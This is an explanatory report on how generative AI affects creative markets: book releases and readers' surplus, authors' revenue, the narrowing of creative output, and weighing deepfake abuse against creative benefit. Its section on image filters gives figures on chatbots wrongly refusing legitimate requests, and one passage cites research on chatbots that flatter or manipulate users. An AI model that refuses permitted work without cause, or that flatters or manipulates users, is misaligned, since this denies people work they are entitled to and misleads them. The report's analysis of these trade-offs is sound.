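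Even so, the number of books with a modest readership rose. Suppose 1,000 books come out in a month and 100 of them, or 10%, find a few hundred readers. If releases triple and only 5% find that many readers, the average book does worse, but there are 150 such books. The study found that the 200 most-used new books in each category each month were no more popular than before, but books at any given rank below the top 200 were more popular.

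AI itself accounts for only part of the difference in use between books made with and without it. Authors who first published after 2022 used AI in more than 40% of their books, compared with about 10% for established authors. Among established authors, the more successful had used it less. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author with and without AI, just over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the tools improved.

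### What the extra books are worth to readers

The tripling of book releases can lower or raise consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. Readers lose if the average book gets worse, but they gain if the larger selection gives them a better chance of finding a book they like.

NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the American economics institute that published the study, separates the effect of lower average quality from the effect of more books. If average quality had fallen but the number of releases had stayed the same, surplus would have fallen by 13%. But releases rose from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, and the greater choice meant that surplus rose by about 5% overall. At the peak release rate, the gain would be about 10%.

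A revision in May 2026 used a simpler comparison. It calculated the surplus from all of a year's new books, then removed the AI books and calculated it again. When new books are a small part of everything people could read or do, the model's formula reduces almost exactly to this:

gain in surplus = (1 / (1 − a))^(1 − σ) − 1

Here *a* is the AI books' share of all use of that year's books, and σ measures how readily new books replace one another. At σ = 0, people who read AI books would otherwise have read no new book, so AI adds the most value. As σ approaches 1, they would have read another new book instead, and the gain disappears. Reimers and Waldfogel set σ to 0.443, a value from their earlier research. Working backwards from their results gives *a*.

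| Year | AI share of releases reached during the year | Implied AI share of use | Gain in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 45% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | Over 60% | 12% | 7.2% |

The 2025 gain would be 9.8% with σ at 0.25 and 3.2% with σ at 0.75. The gain is small because AI books made up most of the new titles but only about an eighth of the use.

These percentages apply only to surplus from books released in the same year. The gain must be a smaller share of what readers get from all books, including older ones.

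The method may also overstate the gain by treating every AI book as one that wouldn't exist without AI. An established author might have written the same thriller anyway. The calculation also assumes that buyers got what they expected. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated content to the company but doesn't tell customers, so some may have bought books they would have rejected had they known. The calculation also leaves out the time buyers spend searching through more titles, which is the main harm in the University of Florida's model of AI slop.

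The estimate has changed a great deal since the first version in January 2026, when Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could eventually raise surplus from books "by a quarter to a half". The current revision, Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), says only that AI books raised it "modestly". It is fairly safe to say that surplus rose, since extra books that some people choose to read are likely worth something to them, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

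### What each book earns

Consumer surplus leaves out authors' income. If a reader buys an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one and enjoys it just as much, the human author loses a sale even though the reader is no worse off.

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. A major publisher supplied daily Amazon sales data through June 2026. The researchers ran a Pangram detector on each book's full text, which should catch AI-written chapters that checking only a short preview would miss. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

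| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The sample excludes books that rarely sold, which helps explain why its AI share is well below the one Reimers and Waldfogel found. The table covers each book's launch period. In the second quarter of 2026, books with over 25% AI text accounted for about 20% of the sample's sales. Most of these books sold little, but the most successful brought in $643,000 in a year, before Amazon's cut.

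In the study, 19.2 times as many books sold at least one copy in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but revenue was only 8.9 times as high. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by about 54%.

That fall is a poor measure of dilution because the sample contains no books from before 2023. In the sample's first quarter, every book was new. By the first quarter of 2026, the sample included 13 quarters of releases, many well past their peak sales. Growth would look large in such a sample even if the market hadn't changed.

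Suppose 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, the average is $1,000 per book. In the thirteenth, 1,300 books are selling, but 1,200 of them earn only $100, so the average is $169. Revenue per selling book has fallen by 83%, although each new book earns as much as the first ones did.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem. They compared books released in different years by their revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale, so each book had the same time to sell. Revenue per selling book rose for 2024 releases, but for 2025 releases it was below the 2023 level. It fell in six of eight genre groups.

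Between 2023 and 2025, revenue per book fell in seven of the eight groups even among books with no detected AI text. The overall average could not show this loss, because adding many poor sellers would lower it without hurting anyone else's sales. In the eighth group, fantasy, supernatural and horror, revenue per book rose by 35%. AI had reached this group later and less than the others, as one would expect if AI books caused the losses elsewhere.

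Successful authors' adoption of AI probably doesn't explain the no-AI group's lower average, even though it would have removed their books from that group. Reimers and Waldfogel found that successful authors were less likely to adopt AI, which, if anything, should have raised the average for the books that remained.

The evidence is still much weaker than in the image studies. It includes no sales data from before ChatGPT, and 2023 may have been an unusually good year. Genres also go in and out of fashion, and one exception among eight isn't enough to distinguish those shifts from the effects of AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational.

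The team also ranked the sampled books in each genre by sales. Books without AI text held 88% of the top 25 places where AI books were rarest and 63% where they were most common. This difference is partly arithmetic, because AI books will take more of the top places when they make up more of the titles, even if no human-written book sells fewer copies.

The study also found that human-written books' lead in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. Subscribers pay nothing extra to borrow another book, which may make them more willing to try an unknown author. But the sales data don't separate borrowing from buying, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

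### Writing as much for less money

Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI had driven established authors out of the market. They tracked everyone who debuted between 2010 and 2022 in eight subjects, from romantic fantasy to world history, and adjusted for how output changes over a career. These authors' releases were steady until mid-2023 and then rose. According to the current revision, the increase came from books containing AI text, while their output of other books was stable.

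This is compatible with lower earnings per book. Suppose an author publishes two novels a year that earn $5,000 each, and dilution cuts this to $4,000 each. If the author still publishes two, annual income falls from $10,000 to $8,000. With AI, the author might publish three and earn $12,000. The number of releases doesn't fall in either case, so counting them would not reveal any harm.

Authors may keep writing because they enjoy it or hope the next book will do better. A novel can also take a year or more to write, so a fall in earnings in 2025 may not have reduced releases by the end of that year. The study of established authors has no comparison group unaffected by AI, so it can't show whether they would have published even more without AI competition.

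The two studies are harder to reconcile on how well human-written books do. Reimers and Waldfogel found that average use of these books stayed roughly constant, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that their revenue fell in most genres. Falling prices probably don't explain the difference, because revenue in the sample of novels grew faster than the number of copies sold.

The kind of average used may explain part of the difference. Suppose nine books earn $100 each and a tenth earns $10,000. If the bestseller's revenue halves, average revenue per book falls by 46%. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of use, which gives a drop from 10 readers to five the same weight as a drop from 10,000 to 5,000. Applied to the revenue of these ten books, that method gives a fall of only 7%.

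But they also report that the distribution of use among human-written books looked similar from year to year, so this can't be the full answer. They covered 30 book categories and estimated use over six years, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only genre fiction in its first three months. Novelists in crowded genres could be losing sales while cookbook and history writers are not.

### Who gains and who loses

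Newcomers using AI have expanded their presence the most. On Pixiv, illustrators who joined after NovelAI's launch made about 90% of all AI-generated content. Of these newcomers, those who mainly used AI posted around 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as established illustrators.

Established creators who adopt AI can also gain, but many don't continue. Of 824 author names with a first novel containing substantial AI text, 385 released another in the following year. Three-quarters of those 385 published more often than before.

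Buyers with unusual needs benefit from greater variety, particularly in small image markets. Readers get some extra books they like, usually at lower prices. Platforms can earn a commission no matter who made the work, so they may profit even when human creators lose.

The clearest losers are established artists who don't use AI, especially prolific illustrators and people who supply specialised stock images. Self-published genre novelists probably lose too, though the evidence is less certain. A reader who wants only human writing also loses when a shop doesn't reveal which books contain AI text, but the surplus calculation counts that reader's purchase as a benefit.

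Losses like these could affect American copyright cases over AI training. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) said that market dilution might decide whether such training is fair use, but found no evidence of dilution in that case.

Tracking each author's total income across all pen names, starting before 2022, would give better evidence. Revenue per book can fall while a productive author earns more, and authors who quit drop out of the average.

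## Testing whether individual gains make work more alike

Audiences can lose variety even when every work they see is better than it would have been without AI. When many people take suggestions from the same model, they often get good ideas that are nearly the same. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. People working alone all had different ideas, while 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with someone else's. Nine participants independently called their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

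None of the nine could have noticed the problem from their own work. In another experiment that Youngblood and colleagues cite, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but the group's ideas as a whole were less varied with ChatGPT. In experiments with humour captions and collaborative stories, individual work also improved while the range across the group narrowed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*.

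### Turning works into distances

Researchers usually measure collective diversity with an embedding model, software that turns each work into a list of numbers (a vector) representing its meaning. They then average the distances between all pairs of vectors. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for a made-up example.

| | Story A | Story B | Story C | Distances between pairs | Average |
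|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | (0, 0) | (6, 0) | (0, 8) | 6, 8, 10 | 8 |
| With AI | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

Collective diversity has halved here, even if readers like each of the AI-assisted stories more.

The result depends on how similarity is measured. Jo and Raghavan used seven embedding models and several measures of shared wording. In their short-story experiment, stories written with AI were no more alike in wording than those written without it, but were more alike on most of the embedding measures.

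In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) checked their embedding measure against human judgement. Three people sorted batches of 20 answers, grouping those that expressed the same idea. The number of groups had a correlation of 0.98 with the embedding measure across ten batches.

An average distance between works also can't show whether AI works replaced other works or were added to them. Suppose a gallery holds 100 pictures that all differ equally from one another, and someone adds 100 identical AI pictures that differ from the originals by the same amount. About a quarter of random pairs now consist of two identical AI pictures, so the average distance falls by about a quarter, although visitors can still see every original.

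### What happens as more people use the same AI

Nguyen and colleagues had online participants write either very short stories or hypotheses, such as why the stars might be vanishing one by one. They collected 2,200 works of each kind, covering 11 ways of dividing the work between a person and an AI. They then mixed works made with and without AI to simulate different levels of adoption. If a share *x* of people use the AI:

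diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

*H* is the diversity of works made without AI, *A* is the diversity of works made with it, and *M* is the average difference between a work made with AI and one made without it. Their respective weights are the chances that a random pair contains two works made without AI, two made with it, or one of each.

Suppose *H* and *M* are both 1 and users simply copy the AI's answers, which are a third as varied as human ones. The team measured about that ratio for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a side test. Diversity falls to 0.83 when half of people use the AI, 0.46 when 90% do and 0.33 when everyone does. The early loss is small because few pairs contain two AI works. A study of a market where few people use AI could therefore find little narrowing and poorly predict what happens as more people adopt it.

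Real users choose whether to accept help, so the team also offered AI help to three groups of 50 people and let them refuse it. The table compares each group, including those who refused, with people who had no AI. The results for people without AI are set at 100.

| What the AI offered | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 84 | 124 | 60 |
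| A draft to edit | 53% | 94 | 103 | 79 |
| Ideas only | 67% | 105 | 95 | 88 |

Differences of a few points could easily be chance, but the trade-off is clear at the extremes. Copying improved quality and saved the most time, but it narrowed the range of work. Ideas alone kept the range wide but did not improve quality.

The larger experiments also supported having people write the final version. When everyone used AI for ideas and wrote the answer themselves, hypotheses were more varied than without AI, and stories were only slightly less varied. Work was less varied when people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the answer.

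This seems to contradict Doshi and Hauser, who found that AI ideas made stories more alike. But their writers received three-sentence story ideas, while Nguyen and colleagues' writers received AI phrases of three to five words, which left them much more to invent.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) cites a review of earlier work that gives the opposite advice: AI ideas narrow the range, while AI refinement of human ideas mostly doesn't. The difference may depend on what counts as "refinement". Nguyen and colleagues told the AI to be as creative as possible and to adapt the person's draft freely, which is far more than proofreading.

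More varied agents also help. In some versions, the AI switched among five models and took on personas, such as a crime-novel enthusiast from Washington. If everyone copied its answers, this raised diversity, measured as a percentage of the human-only level, by 44 to 46 points, and personas alone accounted for more than half of that gain. When people wrote from AI ideas, the change was between −2 and +8 points, so varied agents help most when people contribute little themselves. Another remedy is to give each user several assistants at once, though *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that this can distract or overload people.

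### Seventy-three websites

Li and colleagues point out that most research on this subject looks at people who stay in charge and use AI as an assistant. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program or website in ordinary language and AI builds the whole thing. Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 websites that graduate students made this way, each for a different business, including taco trucks, a yoga studio and a school in India. The grading rewarded original design that avoided a generic AI look.

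Many of the sites still looked alike. The researchers estimated the effective number of designs at six to twelve, counting near-duplicates as roughly one. Two students working for different IT consultancies produced the most similar pair. Half the sites used the same typeface, Inter, for their main text.

The builders' sense of control, satisfaction and ratings of their own sites had no detectable link to how distinctive the sites were. Nine students recorded themselves thinking aloud as they worked, and only 3.4% of their 440 spoken judgements were about originality.

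The study can't show that AI caused the similarity, because it has no comparison group of sites built another way. All the students took the same course, and earlier research found that websites were already growing more alike after 2007.

Boussioux and colleagues argue that the businesses were about twice as varied as the designs, with an effective number of 21.6 kinds. But that figure comes from sorting the businesses into 31 narrow types. With the study's nine broad sectors, the same formula gives about seven, which is within the range for the designs.

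### Predicting the loss before release

Testing every new model on hundreds of people is slow and expensive. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) propose having the model alone generate 50 answers to a task, then comparing the diversity of those answers with that of answers from people without AI. A ratio of 1 between the two means the model's answers are as varied as people's.

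Researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses for common objects. The ratio was below 1 for every model on every task. It was worst for GPT-5.4's slogans, at 0.18, but varied personas raised it to about 0.93. Personas helped in eight of the nine cases, so developers can evidently fix much of the problem before release.

The size of the shortfall depends on the measure. The uses Claude suggested for objects scored 0.31 with an embedding model, but 0.72 when the researchers counted how often two answers named the same basic use.

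The method also measures only the AI's own output, not what people do with it. In Nguyen and colleagues' side test, GPT-5.4's own answers were a third as diverse as human answers, but answers that people wrote from its ideas were 98% as diverse. A low ratio is therefore closer to a worst case, in which everyone copies the AI, than to a forecast. Nguyen and colleagues roughly halved the average prediction error, compared with using the adoption rate alone, by also estimating how strongly the AI shapes users' work. They based that estimate on data from another model with the same interface.

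### When originality pays

Jo and Raghavan argue that many experiments exaggerate how much AI makes work alike because participants have no reason to stand out. They tested this in two randomised trials with a preregistered main analysis. One was the short-story experiment. In the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group had a chatbot, which they had to use at least once but could otherwise ignore.

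The researchers also varied how participants could earn a bonus. Some competed to be among the most original, while others had to meet a standard of technical quality, regardless of how many people met it.

On six of the seven embedding measures in the pitch trial, AI users who competed on originality wrote more varied pitches than those offered a quality bonus. On one common measure, where 1 means identical, AI raised the similarity of pitches by 0.117 under the quality bonus but by 0.030 under the originality bonus, a reduction of about three-quarters. The reduction was between 66% and 79% on four general-purpose measures, though with wide margins of error. It was only 8% and 28% on two measures designed to capture style.

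The typical person competing on originality still took about 67% of their pitch's three-word sequences from the chatbot, compared with 87% for the typical person working for quality. Those competing on originality spent little extra effort on prompts, so most of the added variety probably came from their own editing.

In the story trial, most estimates were in the same direction, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Each combination of tool and bonus had only 50 writers, half as many as in the pitch trial.

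The originality bonus reduced the narrowing but did not eliminate it. Across both trials and both bonuses, work written with AI was significantly more alike than work written without it in 19 of 28 comparisons. Work written for the originality bonus had slightly lower technical quality, but that doesn't explain its added variety, which also appeared among pitches with the same quality score.

The trials had no group with an ordinary flat payment, so they can't show how much an originality bonus would change normal behaviour. Under the quality standard, people were rewarded for covering the camera's features and were told that originality wouldn't count, which probably made their pitches more alike. However, on six of the seven measures, the choice of bonus made less difference among people writing without AI than among those using it, so the scoring rules are unlikely to explain the whole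 result.

Practice with AI may not solve the problem either. Participants who kept more of the chatbot's text in their stories had more experience writing with AI.

### After people stop, and outside the laboratory

Some evidence suggests that people's work stays more alike even after they stop using AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a seven-day experiment with a follow-up 30 days later. Participants' creativity fell back once they lost access to ChatGPT, but their work remained more alike.

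*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 19 studies by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer. They found that AI made people's work more alike overall, especially when people were looking for solutions to a defined problem. A few of the studies gave people new tasks afterwards, and some of the similarity carried over, though the reviewers call this evidence preliminary. The experiment by Liu and colleagues may be among those few, so the review isn't necessarily independent support for it.

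People can also widen their range of ideas by remembering what AI showed them. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI players introduced a strategy that only one person in 600 discovered alone. The strategy then persisted through four generations of human players without AI.

The review found a small but statistically significant drop in variety in studies outside the laboratory, which compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools spread. Such comparisons can mix AI's effect with other changes over time. In the board game Go, for example, the variety of opening moves peaked in the early 1980s and was falling long before AI could beat the best players.

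The total number of novel works can grow while the average work becomes more ordinary, as Zhou, Lee and Gu found among digital artists. Goldberg and Lam found that new images on a stock-image site became more varied. In both cases AI added many works, whereas most laboratory experiments compare equal numbers of works made with and without AI.

### How much the narrowing should count

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) describes diversity as a public good that everyone draws on but nobody has much reason to protect. Under the adoption formula, if 50 people out of 100 already copy the AI's answers, one more person who does so lowers the group's diversity by less than one percentage point. But according to Nguyen and colleagues' data, that person gets an answer that scores about 60% higher than one written alone, with almost no work.

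Users have a reason to care about similarity when their own success depends on standing out. Azad and Baten calculate that once 25 other people use the same model, its benefits must make up for more than 96% of what distinctiveness is worth to the user. That percentage is only illustrative, because their formula treats extra similarity between two works as a chance of duplication. Jo and Raghavan's trials are better evidence that people respond when originality is rewarded.

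But people can't easily avoid resembling work they have never seen. An AI company can compare many users' results, so it can more easily warn users that their work is similar or steer them towards different results. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes a tool that pushes AI text away from common answers. In computer tests, it raised diversity by 85% to 167%. Of 16 regular AI users who tried it, 11 said they would use its strongest version for several tasks, compared with three for ordinary versions.

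Switching to another company's chatbot is a less dependable remedy. Dolan describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which answers from 22 chatbots were more alike than those from 102 people. Making the chatbots' answers more random led to nonsense.

Greater similarity reduces the benefit of AI but usually doesn't cancel it. Similarity can even be harmless, since people tend to prefer typical designs at first sight. If 100 families make picture books with the same plot, they lose little because no family reads the others' books, but if 100 research groups test the same AI-suggested hypothesis, they may all miss the right one.

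## Comparing harms and benefits

The harms and benefits are measured in different units. The harms include victims and lost sales, while the benefits include better-rated stories and a wider choice of books. A reader can still compare them by asking how much AI adds to each, who bears the harm and who gets the benefit, and whether anyone can block the harmful use without blocking the creative one. If nobody can, the hardest question is whether it is right to accept the harm for the sake of the benefit, but many cases can be settled without answering it.

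### What AI adds to each side

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, which is how much risk a technology adds. The paper is about open-weight models, but the steps work for any generator, and similar questions work for benefits. The middle column below summarises the paper's assessment of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The right-hand column applies the steps to an invented example, a parent making a picture book.

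| Step | Harm: intimate images | Benefit: a family picture book |
|---|---|---|
| Name the use and the user | Individuals and online groups fake sexual images of people they know and of public figures | A parent who can't draw makes a book for one child |
| What happened before | People used Photoshop, then face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women | The parent used clip art, paid an illustrator or gave up |
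| What already helped | Platforms removed images, and a non-profit coordinated removals | Free templates, or a friend who draws |
| Evidence of what AI adds | Non-experts can make sexual images of a chosen person, and real cases have caused clear harm | Compare similar parents with and without AI |
| How easily people can respond | Nobody can recall models that run on a phone, but sites can remove variants tailored for abuse | How easily the parent could get an equally good book another way |
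| What remains uncertain | Whether offenders will move to anonymous or encrypted services | Whether the family values the book |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open-weight models add considerable risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and that defending against it looks hard. They also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

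Claims about benefits can overlook what people did before. The artists whom Zhou and Lee studied eventually posted about 25% more pictures after adopting AI. If one of them now posts 125 pictures, only about 25 are extra. For the other 100, the benefit is any time AI saved or quality it added. Some of the gain may also come from losses to other artists.

How much harm a new model appears to add depends on the baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI organisations have no shared baseline for marginal risk and also benchmark their models against competitors' models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each open-weight release against the previous one as a "slippery slope". If every new image model makes 10% more abuse possible than the last, each looks acceptable by comparison, but the total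 more than doubles after eight releases. A fixed baseline, such as 2021, avoids this problem. Comparing a model with current tools still helps answer narrower questions, such as what one company would achieve by withholding it.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that attention to catastrophes and identifiable incidents can obscure harms that build up through daily use. The paper discusses chatbots that flatter or manipulate users and erode their privacy, but the narrowing of creative work could build up in the same way, since no single story does noticeable damage. The paper doesn't assume that repeated use is harmful, and it calls for research that follows the effects over time.

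### Who bears the harm and who gets the benefit

Adding different harms into a single total hides whether the people harmed chose the risk or gained anything from it. A writer who relies on AI and loses some skill has at least chosen to take that risk, but a woman whose photograph a stranger turns into a fake nude with AI did not choose it and gains nothing.

Women are also less willing than men to allow such images. During the Grok episode in January, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 Americans whether public AI tools should be allowed to make pictures of real adults in underwear, lingerie or bikinis. 14% of men and 5% of women said yes. More would allow realistic images of public figures, including 27% of men and 10% of women.

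Money can make up for some losses better than others. It can't remove a sexual image from strangers' phones, but a bookshop that profits from AI books could pay novelists whose sales have fallen, and everyone might end up better off. That possibility doesn't help novelists who are never paid.

### Whether the harm can be blocked separately

A harmful use is separable if a filter or rule can block it without blocking most creative use. Judging a filter requires knowing both how often it lets harmful requests through and how often it refuses legitimate ones. If a company published only the rate of harmful output, it could get a perfect score by refusing every request.

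OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives both rates for the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers tried to get past the safeguards. It also tested prompts written by software and prompts meant to reflect real use. It ran each test with filters on prompts and finished images, then again with the chatbot also able to refuse.

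| Test prompts | Forbidden output, filters only | Forbidden output, with chatbot refusals | Wrongful refusals, filters only | Wrongful refusals, with chatbot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Written by software | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Reflecting real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Allowing the chatbot to refuse requests reduced forbidden output by about a third on the testers' prompts, but it more than doubled wrongful refusals. Both changes were tiny on the prompts reflecting real use. Those prompts contained only text, so they don't show how the system handles uploaded photographs.

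When abuse is rarer, the extra safeguard turns away more legitimate requests for each forbidden picture it stops. Suppose one request in 100 breaks the rules, and treat the percentages as shares of rule-breaking and legitimate requests. At the testers' rates, the chatbot turns away about 530 legitimate requests for each extra forbidden picture it stops, compared with about 100 at the real-use rates. A user can often reword a harmless request in a minute, so either number of refusals may be justified to stop a fake nude of a schoolchild, but probably not to stop a mildly gory cartoon.

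The testers' rates may exaggerate the drawbacks of filtering, because people probing a filter tend to make borderline requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the safety document for a later generator, warns that its own adversarial test results don't show how often such prompts arise in normal use.

No published study appears to measure both the harm a tool does to people and the creative value it provides in the same setting. OpenAI's test comes closest, but it counts forbidden pictures instead of victims and treats every legitimate request as equally valuable. OpenAI also wrote the rules, ran the test and sells the tool. Goldberg and Lam measured buyers' purchases and the decline of non-AI work on one stock-image site, but their study didn't cover abuse or fraud. When X restricted Grok in January 2026, researchers with access to X's data could have counted abusive edits, ordinary edits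 and victims' complaints before and after each restriction.

### Whether a benefit can offset a harm

Some people would add up all the harms and benefits and allow whatever does more good than harm. *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues along these lines. It grants that pornographic deepfakes hurt people, but says that two years with good deepfake tools had done "minimal harm", and it opposes "the Fun Police". One advantage of this approach is that it makes trade-offs explicit. A society that allows cameras, for example, has already accepted some abuse of them, even if nobody weighed that abuse against the benefits.

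If enough people get a small pleasure, the total can outweigh any injury. If 100 million people each get 10 cents' worth of fun from a feature, the benefit is $10 million. With 100 victims, that benefit outweighs the harm unless each injury is valued at $100,000 or more. With a billion users and the same 100 victims, the threshold rises to $1 million, although the victims have suffered the same harm.

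Defenders of adding up harms and benefits can reply by giving severe injuries extra weight, but the result then depends on the weight chosen, which is a moral judgement. The sum also needs accurate counts, but the LessWrong post predates the Grok episode, and press reports and hotlines miss many victims of the kind that surveys find.

Child-protection groups reject weighing harms against creative benefits where abuse is involved. Kerry Smith, chief executive of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), says that technology "should never come at the expense of a child's safety and wellbeing" and calls safety by design "non-negotiable". On this view, abuse violates the victim's rights and other people's enjoyment is irrelevant, just as a film's popularity would not excuse its director for assaulting an actor.

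Taken literally, this argument would also rule out cameras and pencils, since people use them to abuse others too. A defender can answer that the right forbids abuse and requires toolmakers to take reasonable care, but doesn't forbid every tool that someone might misuse. This fits the IWF's demands that companies be required to test models and build in safeguards before release, and Smith accepts that AI "can offer much in a positive sense". However, deciding what care is reasonable still requires weighing harms against benefits, because someone has to decide how many harmless requests an extra safeguard may block. The argument also barely applies to slop or lost sales, which don't involve abusing anyone.

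AI companies and civil-liberties groups tend to start from the freedom to create. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the company's 2025 image policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang argues that AI company employees shouldn't decide what people may create, and that asking whether better memes are worth the risk of offensive ones undervalues "small moments of delight, humor, and connection". Restrictions also do harm that nobody sees, because the works they prevent are never made. For example, the model used to refuse to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavier was offensive.

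The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, makes a legal version of the argument. Its *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) describes AI as "an expressive tool" whose users keep their constitutional rights. FIRE was tracking bills in 14 states that would criminalise some AI depictions of politicians, and it worries that officials could use such laws against critics. In a Morning Consult poll for FIRE (2025), 28% of respondents said government regulation of AI content would make them less likely to share things on social media, though people don't always act as they tell pollsters they will.

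Critics can object that if a company waits for proof of harm, somebody has to be hurt first, and that proof may never emerge when the abuse happens in private chats. OpenAI also earns money from the use it is judging, and its policy puts the burden on public figures to opt out of being depicted. Jang replies that a company can revise its rules as it learns, and that OpenAI chose stronger protection for under-18s from the start. This is a fair defence of a hosted service, but it fails for open-weight models because developers can't recall them.

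Many artists dispute the benefits because some of what AI users gain in sales and attention is taken from artists whose work trained the tools. AI users may lose something too. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report that 51% of users of AI models like ChatGPT felt at least sometimes that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, and 39% sometimes felt they were cheating.

Audiences can share the artists' objection even when AI makes none of the finished work. Cobb (2026), in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*, reports that fans suspected an AI had written a script for Hank Green, a popular science YouTuber. Green denied reading from a script but admitted using AI for research, and the backlash was swift and strong.

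The market evidence limits this argument. Total sales rose on the stock-image site, so AI users didn't only take sales from others, and a family picture book made with AI may take nothing from anyone. Rainie and Anderson also found users who said AI had inspired them to make something better than they could have made alone. Artists can reply that a buyer's gain doesn't compensate the illustrator who lost the job, and that taking art without permission is wrong even if the public benefits. These objections are about fairness and consent, so evidence of larger benefits doesn't refute them.

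### An illustration: editing photographs of real people

Suppose a hosted service handles a million photo edits a day, and 10,000 of them are attempts to make a sexual image of someone without their consent. In OpenAI's test of erotic content with prompts from outside testers, filters alone let through 2.9% of forbidden output and wrongly refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. At those rates, the service would stop about 9,700 abusive images and miss 290.

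Most ordinary edits, such as brightening a landscape, would never trigger the filter. Suppose that 5% of ordinary edits could, because they involve swimwear or life drawing, for example. The filter would then wrongly refuse about 4,400 edits, or fewer than one in 200 legitimate ones.

All the positions above support this filter. It prevents far more harm than it causes, protects people's rights, responds to a harm that victims have demonstrated, and places no burden on other artists. They disagree about the 290 images that remain. In the same test, letting the chatbot refuse as well lowered forbidden output to 2.1% and raised wrongful refusals to 11.6%. Here that would stop another 80 abusive images and block about 1,400 more ordinary edits. Someone who thinks no benefit can offset abuse would accept that trade-off, and so would many people who add up the harms on each side.

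A more cautious rule also blocks harmless uses. OpenAI's image generator launched with a ban on editing realistic photographs of children, enforced by software that spotted 97% of the children in a test set. One in five images that it classed as showing a child didn't show one, partly because OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children. Over a quarter of the test images showed children. If only a tenth of uploads did, nearly half the blocked images would be mistakes. Even when the software is right, the ban stops a parent from turning a child's birthday photo into a cartoon. That is a loss, but a small one compared with the harm of an abuse image.

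A filter also can't determine whether the person in an image consented to it. It may block someone editing their own beach photograph, or allow an image that the subject would hate. The trade-off is small only for hosted services. With open-weight models, preventing abuse means acting against tailored variants of the models, or against the people who make and share the images.

### An illustration: publishing books in bulk

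Suppose 1,000 AI-written novels enter a genre where 1,000 other new novels had been earning $1,000 each. The 100,000 readers who browse the genre each spend an extra five minutes looking for a book, and they value their time at $10 an hour. All these amounts are invented, and they exclude Amazon's share.

| Who gains or loses | Amount |
|---|---|
| Readers, from finding more books they like | +$80,000 |
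| Readers, from extra search time | −$83,000 |
| AI novelists, after their costs | +$150,000 |
| Other novelists, from lost sales | −$100,000 |
| Total | +$47,000 |

If the extra search takes ten minutes instead of five, the total becomes a loss of $37,000. Whether society gains therefore depends on the search time, which the studies of the book market haven't measured.

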